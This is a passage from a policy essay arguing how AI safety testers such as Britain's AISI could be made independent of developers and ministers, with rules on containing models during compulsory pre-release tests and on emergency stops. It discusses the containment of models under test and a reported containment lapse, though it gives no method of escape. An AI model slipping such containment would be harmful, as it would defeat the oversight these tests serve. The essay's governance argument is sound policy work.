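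These rules would delay some releases because of real containment faults unrelated to the model. The delays are worth accepting, since a developer that gains nothing from stopping a test can stop it whenever it is worried.

### Testers that no developer can dismiss

Government institutes avoid several of these problems. No developer can dismiss AISI, and AISI does not lose a customer when it writes a harsh report. But developers can still decline to give it access to their models. To be as independent as a bank supervisor, AISI would need a legal right to test certain models before release.

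That right would change who is responsible for an accident. A developer that voluntarily gives AISI a model with its filters off should still ask how AISI will contain it. But if the law compelled the developer to hand the model over, AISI would have to take responsibility for containment, because it would be unfair to hold the developer responsible for a network it had no power to inspect or refuse. Banks are not responsible for their regulators' data leaks either.

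Someone would then need to supervise AISI's containment, because a public institute can also leave a network open, as AISI did in July 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could inspect AISI's environments without having any say over AISI's conclusions. The developer should still be able to cut off the model in an emergency, but the Centre should decide when the test can resume. Otherwise, a developer could use the emergency stop to escape a compulsory test.

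Government testers also face pressure that commercial ones do not. Ministers may want AI companies to invest in their country, or may prefer not to publicise a failure by their own institute. The head of Britain's National Audit Office, which examines government spending, is an officer of the House of Commons whom ministers cannot dismiss. Parliament could give the head of AISI similar protection and let the institute publish without a minister's approval.
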